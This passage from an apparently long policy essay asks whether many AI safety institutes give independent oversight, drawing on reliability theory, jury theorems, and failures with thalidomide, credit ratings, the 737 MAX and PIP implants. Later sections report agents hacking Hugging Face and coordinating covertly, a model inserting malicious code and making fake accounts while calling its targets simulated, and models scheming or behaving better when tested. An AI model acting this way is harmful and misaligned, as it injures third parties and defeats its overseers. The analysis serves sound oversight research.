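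In this case, however, more institutes would help. Each has a one-in-five chance of recognising a hard model, so twenty institutes would all miss a dangerous model only about 0.2% of the time. In the beta-factor model, extra institutes don't help because the common cause defeats all of them. Adding institutes therefore helps if a shared weakness makes a danger hard to see, but not if it makes the danger impossible to see. For example, if a developer withholds the only version of a model that would reveal the danger, no number of institutes will find it.

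### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For one program by method A and one by method B, the equation becomes:

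P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if each method tends to succeed on inputs where the other fails. Both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all dangerous models are dangerous because of what they know and half because of what they can do with software tools. One institute relies on written questions and misses 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second. Another watches models carry out tasks, and its miss rates are reversed. Each misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same dangerous model 4% of the time, but in this example both miss it only 1.75% of the time. Two institutes that relied on written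 questions would both miss it 6.25% of the time.

Nobody should count on a negative covariance without evidence. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived, and a positive one in the programs from Knight and Leveson's study. Establishing the negative one took 13 programs by one method and 29 by the other, far more than a real project would write. Even without a negative covariance, a mixed pair will do better than a pair that uses one method twice, as long as the methods are equally good on average and tend to fail on somewhat different inputs. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, if the system fails only when every version fails, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods, other things being equal. For example, with five versions and three methods,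 a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one.

Two checks that use different methods can do worse than two versions of the better method if the other method is much weaker. Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families.

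Whether variety helps also depends on the decision rule. Littlewood and colleagues warn that variety can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose that three institutes, A, B and C, each miss 20% of dangerous models. If they all miss the same 20%, the majority also misses 20%. But if A and B both miss one tenth of the models, B and C another tenth, and A and C a third tenth, each institute still misses 20% while the majority misses 30%. If one objection were enough to stop a release, the institutes in the second case would catch every dangerous model.

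### Majority votes on shared evidence

Political theorists encountered the same problem when studying juries. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published an optimistic result in 1785. If jurors vote independently and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and a huge jury is almost certain to. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

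The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that votes can be related even when no voter influences another. Jurors who vote by secret ballot will still tend to be right together and wrong together if they hear the same witness, reason by the same method or sit in the same hot room. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion can still hold if the correlation between votes is small enough on average.

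*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) studies a case much closer to that of AI institutes that all rely on one developer. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a developer's information about its models is misleading 10% of the time, and the institutes have no other information, the majority of even a thousand institutes will be right no more than 90% of the time.

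Considering each body of evidence separately restores the independence that Condorcet's argument needs, but in some cases jurors are then no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Among jurors who have all seen the same security camera film, one juror's vote gives no further clue to another's. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the film. Nearly every juror will vote to convict, and adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more certain.

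Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a weaker result than Condorcet did, that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Their result requires jurors to meet helpful evidence at least as often as evidence that is misleading to the same degree. This condition is plausible for ordinary trials, in which few witnesses can choose which cases reach the court. It is less plausible when a company with a stake in the verdict chooses the evidence.

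Jurors can also follow a leader. Suppose each member of a group would be right with probability p, but copies one prominent member with probability f. If the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only by not copying and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − f)p. For a very large group to correct its leader, that probability must exceed one half, so f must stay below 1 − 1/(2p), a limit that Dietrich and Spiekermann report. Institutes that are right 80% of the time could therefore correct the British institute only if they copied it in fewer than 37.5% of cases. If they copied it more often, the majority of a large group would repeat most of its mistakes.

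### Whether a correlated network gives no protection

Several bodies with shared sources still protect better than one unless they share all of their risk, in which case β is 1 and every body fails whenever any one does. Eckhardt and Lee describe this extreme for software, where several versions are no better than one if every fault is common to all of them.

Anything short of that leaves some benefit. With a beta factor of 0.1, ten bodies cut the chance of total capture from 20% to 2%. With a beta factor of 0.5, they cut it to 10%, though a second body alone achieves nearly all of that reduction. Extra versions also helped in the software experiments. When researchers combined Knight and Leveson's programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the groups failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs. In another experiment that Littlewood and colleagues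 review, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

These improvements are large, but much smaller than they would be if failures were independent. If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently at their individual rates, voting in threes would have cut failures more than 600-fold. The tenfold figure is also an average, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A government with one excellent institute therefore can't assume that a committee of three ordinary ones would do better.

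The effect of correlation also depends on the decision rule. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model gets through ten bodies, each with about a 20% chance of capture, as the shared part of that risk grows.

| Decision rule | Nothing shared (β = 0) | A tenth shared (β = 0.1) | Half shared (β = 0.5) | Everything shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection stops release | About 1 in 10 million | 2% | 10% | 20% |
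| A majority of six decides | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10% | 20% |
| One approval is enough | 89% | 87% | About 70% | 20% |

Shared risk does harm when one objection is enough to stop a release, because it makes all ten bodies more likely to fail together. It helps when one approval is enough to allow a release, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases and no body fails in the rest. If the bodies share all their risks, they behave like a single agency and the decision rule no longer matters.

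Shared mistakes also block fewer safe models than independent ones do. Ten bodies with vetoes that each wrongly object to 5% of safe models would together block about 40% of them if their mistakes were independent, but only 5% if they all made the same mistakes. A developer with a safe product may therefore have an honest reason to want every institute to use the same tests.

The beta factor has another weakness when applied to capture. A company that wants to influence regulators can look for whatever they have in common, unlike a vibration, which damages aircraft parts by accident. Suppose that ten small bodies, which each take 1 unit of effort to capture, all depend on a source that takes 3 units to control. Controlling the source reduces the effort the company needs from 10 units to 3 if one objection can stop a release, and from 6 to 3 if a majority decides. If one approval is enough,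 the shared source saves the company no effort. A beta factor estimated from honest mistakes would measure how often the shared source fails by accident, not how little effort it would take to make it fail deliberately.

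## How oversight by many regulators failed or held in other industries

AI institutes are too new for anyone to know how often a shared source would mislead them all. Other industries have had many regulators for decades, and after some of the worst failures, official inquiries and historians worked out which regulators had relied on whom. Four well-known cases concern a sedative, mortgage securities, an airliner and a breast implant.

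### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It also relieved nausea, so doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children.

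Those 46 countries provided fewer than 46 independent checks. Some may have had no regulator for the company to convince, since the European Economic Community did not require official approval of medicines before sale until 1965, when it did so partly because of thalidomide. Regulators elsewhere could treat the drug's popularity abroad as a sign that it was safe. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) describes how this nearly happened in the United States. The American distributor, William S. Merrell, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 and enclosed glowing reports of the drug's use in Europe. The FDA therefore assumed the application was routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey.

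Kelsey was one of 11 people, four of them part-time, who reviewed every new drug application in the country. At the end of the 60-day review period she asked Merrell for better evidence. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she thought Merrell had not shown that thalidomide was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was dangerous. The application relied on anecdotes where she expected clinical data. She showed it to her husband, a government pharmacologist. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that he noticed a claim that the drug had no lethal dose and wrote that no other substance was without one. Merrell sent more studies, and Kelsey rejected those too.

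In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor named Leslie Florence. Patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years had developed tingling in their feet and then their hands, along with cramps and cold extremities, and had improved after they stopped, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merrell had never mentioned these symptoms to Kelsey and later claimed not to have known about them. She asked for more proof of safety. The company's representatives telephoned her repeatedly, complained to her superiors and called her objections "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. She had still not approved the drug when reports of deformed babies began to arrive from abroad.

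Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because the company had to satisfy her before it could sell the drug, and it had failed to do so. Her only alarming evidence about the drug's effects was a letter that Florence, a practising doctor, had published where anyone could read it. The letter was about nerve damage in adults, and Kelsey did not discover that the drug also harms unborn children.

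The case is limited evidence for having many regulators. East Germany never approved the drug either, but in most places nobody stopped it until it had harmed children. The American success depended heavily on one stubborn reviewer, and it was incomplete because Merrell had distributed the drug to American doctors while the application was pending.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a grade from AAA, the safest, down to C. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans at a time into securities, and investors who could not examine every loan relied on their ratings.

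Financial regulators also relied on credit ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, explains that American rules required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, which bank supervisors from many countries negotiated, banks could hold less capital against assets with high ratings. Each country kept its own supervisors and laws, but many of them relied on the same three rating companies to judge whether a mortgage security was safe.

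The rating agencies Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They began mass downgrades in July 2007, which helped bring the market down, and by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that many regulators, including the SEC, had relied on the assumption that AAA securities would remain easy to sell. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes her as calling that reliance "mistaken".

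The rating agencies had a financial reason to be lenient. Investors used to pay for ratings through subscriptions, but in 1970 the agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the bank or company selling a security pays to have it rated. A bank can charge more for a security rated AAA, so if an agency refuses to give that rating, the bank may take that deal and future ones to a competitor. If the agency agrees, it gets paid immediately, while any losses fall later on investors who never hired it.

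Letting banks choose among rating agencies can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each give an undeserved AAA by mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under the "one approval is enough" rule, a bank that can hide the other opinions will get an undeserved AAA 27% of the time.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed inaccurate models and a shortage of staff and other resources, as well as the way rating agencies were paid. Either of the first two problems could have misled regulators even if investors had been paying for the ratings. The regulators' own rules added to the pressure for generous ratings. Buyers would normally want a strict rating because their money is at risk, but a fund that may hold only highly rated securities has some reason to welcome a generous one. Going back to investor subscriptions would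 have left that incentive in place.

Dissent came from inside the rating agencies. Senate investigators published internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011). Both knew in 2006 that borrowers were falling behind on large numbers of high-risk loans, yet they kept giving good ratings to securities built from such loans for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. The SEC could not easily have provided a second opinion, because the law barred it from overseeing the substance of the agencies' rating models.

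The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority called the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that four members dissented from the report. How much of the crisis the ratings caused is still debatable, but the agencies' dependence on those who pay them is harder to dispute. Even so, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law, did little to change who pays. Senate investigators suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would at least give them a reason to be strict.

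### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every country can decide which airliners may use its airspace, but for Boeing's aircraft, foreign authorities had long relied on the judgement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted with its authority while Boeing paid their salaries. An approval in Europe or Asia could therefore depend partly on the work of Boeing's own staff.

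The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. In a later review, the FAA (2022) lists the system's use of a single sensor and its ability to repeat its commands among the safety issues. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In June 2019 the FAA set up a panel to examine its own certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system, with members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and several other places. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came out that October. It found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details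 given to FAA before certification* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design, and that those specialists knew too little about the system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the agency was too little involved to judge Boeing's certification plans properly, and that Boeing's authorised employees had faced "undue pressures". AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the result as a company effectively auditing its own design.

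Having many aviation authorities therefore added little protection at the approval stage. A foreign authority that accepted the FAA's conclusions about MCAS also accepted the gaps in what the FAA knew. In beta-factor terms, most of the risk of missing this fault was shared.

The authorities acted much more independently after the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The European Union and many other governments followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding, and the United States followed on 13 March. The foreign authorities could act without inside knowledge of MCAS because they knew that two aircraft of a new type had crashed within five months, which Boeing could not withhold, and they could close their own airspace without American consent. They may also have copied one another, but in this case copying made them more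 cautious.

Supporters of dispersed oversight can fairly claim the groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX as a modest success. Foreign authorities acted at most two days before the United States, and new evidence might have persuaded the FAA to act by 13 March even if they had not. More importantly, the fleet had kept flying after the first crash. The authorities' independence helped protect passengers on later flights, but they acted only after the second crash, in Ethiopia, had killed 157 people.

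### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold around 300,000 breast implants worldwide, many filled with a silicone gel it was not supposed to use. European rules required a private certifier, called a notified body, to assess such a product before sale. There were more than 80 notified bodies, and a manufacturer could hire any that had the right expertise. One certificate then allowed sale in every EU country (Howe, 2012, *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants*). PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which oversaw the implants' certification in October 1997. The system thus combined issuer-pays, in which the manufacturer pays its certifier, with a rule that one approval was enough.

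That approval may have been sound when TÜV gave it. Howe, a British health minister, found that PIP had won approval for one gel, then secretly switched to another made partly from materials not meant for medical use. He concluded that even the most exhaustive testing before sale would not have prevented the fraud, which makes the checks after approval the more important failure. The French regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected the factory in June 2001 and did not return until March 2010. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012) says that between those inspections the agency left the regulatory checks to TÜV, which did not forward its annual reports. AFSSAPS's longer *Situation update on checking procedures* (2012) says that European law did not require TÜV to send them automatically.

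#### The British enquiry

The British regulator, the MHRA, had doubts about PIP's silicone implants well before 2010. Between 2001 and 2009 it received 269 reports of problems, 240 of them ruptures, out of about 84,000 implants sold in the country. From 2003 it wrote to the company more than 20 times. In December 2006 a surgeon told the agency that there was a "definite problem" and that countless PIP implants had broken in the surgeon's hand while being shown to patients. The surgeon offered further information, but Howe found no sign that the agency asked for an audit of the surgeon's cases.

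In April 2007 the MHRA took its concerns about PIP's incident reporting to the German regulator, which passed them to TÜV. TÜV raised the late reports with PIP, which said they were individual mistakes. The German regulator relayed this answer to the MHRA, which replied that it was reassured. Two national regulators and a certifier had handled the question, but the explanation they passed along came from PIP.

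Howe thought it quite reasonable for the MHRA to accept the answer, because questioning it would have been very unusual under the European system. He was a minister in the department responsible for the MHRA, so he had an interest in defending it. But his defence is also a criticism of the system, which expected a regulator with doubts to take a foreign certifier's word.

#### The Australian and American checks

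Australia's regulator spent 18 months on its own review instead of simply accepting the European certificate, and sent auditors to the French factory in November 2003. Parliament of Australia's *Overview of the PIP breast implants situation* records that they found gaps in a cleanroom floor, doors left open and mislabelled drums of raw material for the implants' shells. They did not report the wrong gel, and Australia let the implants onto its market. Australian regulators have no powers abroad, so they had to arrange the visit with PIP. The clinical data came from PIP's Australian distributor and covered 265 patients for only one year.

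A legally independent second check can therefore still fail if it relies on information from the company and its distributor. Australia's later monitoring had the same weakness. Between 2002 and 2010, its regulator received 34 reports of problems with PIP implants, 31 of them from the manufacturer or its Australian distributor.

The US FDA inspected a PIP factory in May 2000 and warned the company the next month about serious quality-control violations. That warning concerned implants filled with salt water, according to Medical Xpress' *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011), so it did not expose the later fraud. But the FDA never approved PIP's silicone implants. It had restricted all silicone-gel implants in 1992 because of ruptures, leaks and a suspected link to autoimmune disease, and it did not allow general sales again until 2006, when it approved implants from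 two other manufacturers. As with thalidomide, Americans were largely protected because the FDA required evidence even when nobody knew what was wrong with the product.

#### How France found out

The evidence that finally led to an inspection came from doctors and an informant. A surgeon in Marseille began reporting ruptured PIP implants in July 2008, emailed the French regulator, AFSSAPS, that November and sent it a registered letter in October 2009. The agency answered in March 2010. In November 2009 one of its outside experts forwarded photographs of containers of an unapproved raw material, with PIP's name on a label. AFSSAPS says these warnings and a rise in reported ruptures prompted the inspection of March 2010. It suspended the implants before the end of that month.

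Rupture statistics alone would probably not have exposed the fraud. By the end of 2009, French health professionals had reported ruptures in 0.11% of the PIP silicone implants sold, against 0.12% for a competing brand. AFSSAPS, the French regulator, also doubted that an earlier inspection, even an unannounced one, would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud. The agency had an interest in reaching that conclusion because it had not visited PIP for almost nine years, but the failed Australian audit lends it some support.

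The EU has since tightened its rules. The new regulation dates from 2017 and became mandatory in May 2021, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*. Manufacturers still hire the certifiers, but fewer certifiers qualify. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* reports 37 in January 2023, down from 75 in 2013 under the old rules. Each certifier may well be better than before, but manufacturers and regulators now depend on fewer of them.

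### What the successful dissenters had

Regulators who disagreed with their counterparts usually had evidence that the manufacturer had not supplied. Kelsey had a doctor's letter in a medical journal, the French inspectors had an informant's photographs, and the aviation authorities had two crashes. Regulators who had only the company's data, or another regulator's summary of it, tended to agree with the rest.

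However, an outside fact was not enough on its own. The MHRA heard from worried surgeons more than three years before the French inspection, and people at the rating agencies could see that the mortgage market was deteriorating. The MHRA had the power to act against a product, but it lacked proof, and PIP's implants could stay on sale until somebody had it. Merrell, by contrast, could not market thalidomide until it had satisfied Kelsey, so inconclusive evidence like the MHRA's would have been enough to keep a product off sale in her system.

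Most AI institutes are closer to the MHRA's position, and many are weaker, since they cannot order a model's withdrawal. An institute with a vague worry has to back it with evidence strong enough to persuade a government to act, and it will often need the developer's help to get that evidence. Ten institutes with the same vague worry would face much the same difficulty.

The 737 MAX and PIP cases also suggest that regulators become more independent of one another after a product goes on sale. Before then, the manufacturer holds most of the information, and accepting another country's approval saves much work. Afterwards, accidents happen in many places, where doctors, pilots and journalists who do not work for the company can see them. This is encouraging for AI harms that start small and are easy to see, but much less so for a harm that is very large the first time it happens.

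Only part of this history is capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Merrell tried to pressure the FDA and failed. PIP deceived its regulators without needing to win them over. The pressure on Boeing's authorised staff and the banks' influence over the rating agencies are closer to capture, but the people under pressure worked for private companies, and the public regulators were mostly misled indirectly.

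### Limits of the comparison

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often shared reliance fails. Foreign authorities have accepted many American aircraft certificates without a disaster, and approvals that turn out well don't lead to inquiries. People also don't celebrate a lone regulator who keeps a safe and useful drug off the market for years. A fair estimate of the beta factor would need to include these successful approvals and mistaken refusals, along with any shared failures nobody has noticed yet.

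Another difference is that AI models change faster than drugs or implants. Thalidomide was on sale for four years before companies withdrew it, and PIP sold its silicone implants in France for almost nine. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so most customers might be using a model's successor by the time doctors or police had gathered comparable evidence about the original. A developer can also alter a model after an institute has tested it, much as PIP changed its gel after certification, but without having to buy any raw material.

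Software is easier to test in other ways. An institute with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon and repeat the test whenever the developer changes something, whereas nobody could ethically have tested thalidomide on thousands of pregnant women. But harm from AI may be harder to trace. Surgeons who removed a ruptured implant could usually find out who made it, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

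## Developers' control over access to unreleased models

Until a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it only with the developer's permission. A developer that gives permission also chooses which version the testers receive, at what stage of training, and for how long. It decides whether to switch off the safeguards, how much of the model's reasoning and inner workings to reveal, and what the testers may publish.

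If every oversight body gets access to unreleased models on the same terms, they will all miss the dangers that those terms hide. Suppose a restriction completely hides the danger in 5% of dangerous models. Ten institutes working under that restriction will all miss at least that 5%, however skilled they are. If one of them gets wider access and can find the danger in three-fifths of those models, the minimum share that all ten miss falls to 2%. Better tests at the other nine would not lower it further. These figures are illustrative, but they show why one institute with different access can be more useful than several with the usual kind.

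### Safeguards and the choice of version

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters that block suspicious questions and answers. Google DeepMind left both protections in place when it shared its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model with outside testers, apparently including UK AISI, and it did not let them retrain the model. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, which helps testers find out whether it lacks the ability to help a criminal or only refuses to. Ten institutes that tested only the protected version could all report a low risk and so underestimate what a thief could do after stealing the model and removing its protections.

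Some bodies, including CAISI, now get more access. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An unprotected version shows what a model can do but not how well its safeguards work, so an institute also needs the protected version to judge the finished product.

### Why tests of the final version can come too late

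During training, developers periodically save copies of a model, called checkpoints. Outside testers have usually received the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, a third-party evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, points to a July 2026 incident involving agents built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Apollo says tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. On that account, even if several governments had tested the final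 checkpoint, they would all have started too late.

Apollo gives three reasons why final tests are not enough:

- Developers use models internally, often long before release. A model with harmful goals could do serious damage in that period, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. A tester who has only the model cannot find out whether the company monitors all its agents or how it reacts to a warning.
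- Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them.

An earlier essay, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), explains how training could hide a problem that was once visible. The problem is scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at judging when misbehaviour would be noticed and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. A checkpoint from earlier in training may be worse at this judgement or easier to understand, so a tendency to cheat the training process could be visible halfway through and later be hidden but still present.

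The developer's own repairs can add to the problem. A developer that sees bad behaviour may return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training data and resume training. Each repair can be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer may have selected a model that merely avoids showing the behaviour when tested for it. Outside institutes that test only the final model don't know how many rounds there were. If their tests resemble the developer's, they will probably all get the same reassuring result.

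Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review the developer's record of its repairs. In the least intrusive version, an evaluator sends its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the results. This protects the developer's secrets, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a model in ordinary use scheme in the way Apollo fears, so testers would not know exactly what to look for. Apollo also plans to do these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the argument. The case is stronger for dangers during internal use, since the Hugging Face attack actually happened. Final tests are still the best way to learn what customers and criminals could do with the product.

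Tests can also come too early. UK AISI has suggested repeating them throughout a model's life, for instance when the developer connects it to new tools or lets customers retrain it. Ten reports on the version released in March are of little use for judging a version with web access that replaces it in June.

Testers also need time. Some get less than a week with a model before release, and others get more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but not to design, fix and rerun new ones for an unfamiliar model. Institutes that are short of time are therefore likely to run similar tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, names Apollo, METR and CAISI as bodies that lack the time and access for rigorous testing, so the shortage affects both private and government testers. Developers have a reason to keep final tests short, because every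 extra day may delay a launch. Apollo points out that tests during training would avoid this problem, since the developer can keep working while they run.

### Access to reasoning and inner workings

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can hide this text from testers. UK AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows why access to it matters. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an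 attack would harm real people.

A tester who couldn't read the model's reasoning would have seen the attacks but not the excuses. The excuses matter because, without them, a developer could dismiss an attack in a test as harmless play-acting by a model that knew the people involved weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models and recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

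Reading a model's reasoning text may not be enough if the model can deceive its testers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings, because a model that recognises tests could appear harmless during them and behave differently afterwards. If every institute can see only the model's answers, such a model could fool them all.

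Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access. Competitors could use large amounts of reasoning text to train a copy of the model. Apollo thinks developers can manage that risk by keeping the work on their own computers and limiting how much data leaves. Short secrets, such as a new training technique, are harder to protect because an evaluator can't forget them.

Evaluators who work on the developer's computers risk revealing their own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of test questions that evaluators need to keep private. A developer that sees those questions could let them leak into the training of its next model.

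### Limits on publication

A tester may find a danger and be unable to tell anyone outside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week assessment inside OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about that work. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

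Transluce can say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but not what it is. If several evaluators accept the same terms and all find a serious fault in an internal model, the public will get their reports about released models but no report about the fault.

### Whether dependence makes testers more lenient

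Developers may be able to influence testers without asking for anything. Suppose an institute has found a serious fault and expects to test the same developer's next five models. Its officials think a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending that access, so on average they would lose the chance to test one model. Officials who care only about public safety might soften their wording in order to keep testing. Officials at other institutes would face much the same choice, so several institutes could become more lenient at once without discussing it.

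Real agreements create this incentive. Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the second. The claim that testers have given in to this pressure is an inference. Outsiders rarely see drafts or learn which tests an institute decided not to run, so they would find it hard to tell a softened report from an honest, favourable one.

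Some public behaviour is evidence against capture. AISI (2026) described the Mythos 5 attack as a serious incident, even though the institute depends on Anthropic for access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested. A captured institute would probably have avoided that disagreement. Still, this was a fairly easy test of the institute's independence, because the attack happened during its own evaluation, so it had to explain itself, and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

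OpenAI agreed in November to let six Apollo Research staff work inside the company for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain the limits of this work publicly an essential part of the deal. Apollo's head of research soon used that right to complain that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Mercer (2026), in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Whoever is right, Apollo was willing to criticise a company whose permission it needed for its work. But evaluators that chose to keep quiet would not have made the news, so this case is little evidence of how common silence is.

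*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a broader criticism that applies even if testers stay honest. It argues that evaluations make sense only if laws require independent audits and action on bad results, and that work on evaluations diverts effort from passing such laws. The first point applies less in Europe since the Commission gained its powers over developers in August 2026. It still applies fairly well to Britain and the United States, because developers there can limit a test and ignore its results.

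### The dispute over British access in 2026

In September 2026 the British institute lost early access to an important American model. The US government was already involved in decisions about access. In July, after the June export order, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

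On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. A week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Jones (2026) noted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

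On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) describes the reporting in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

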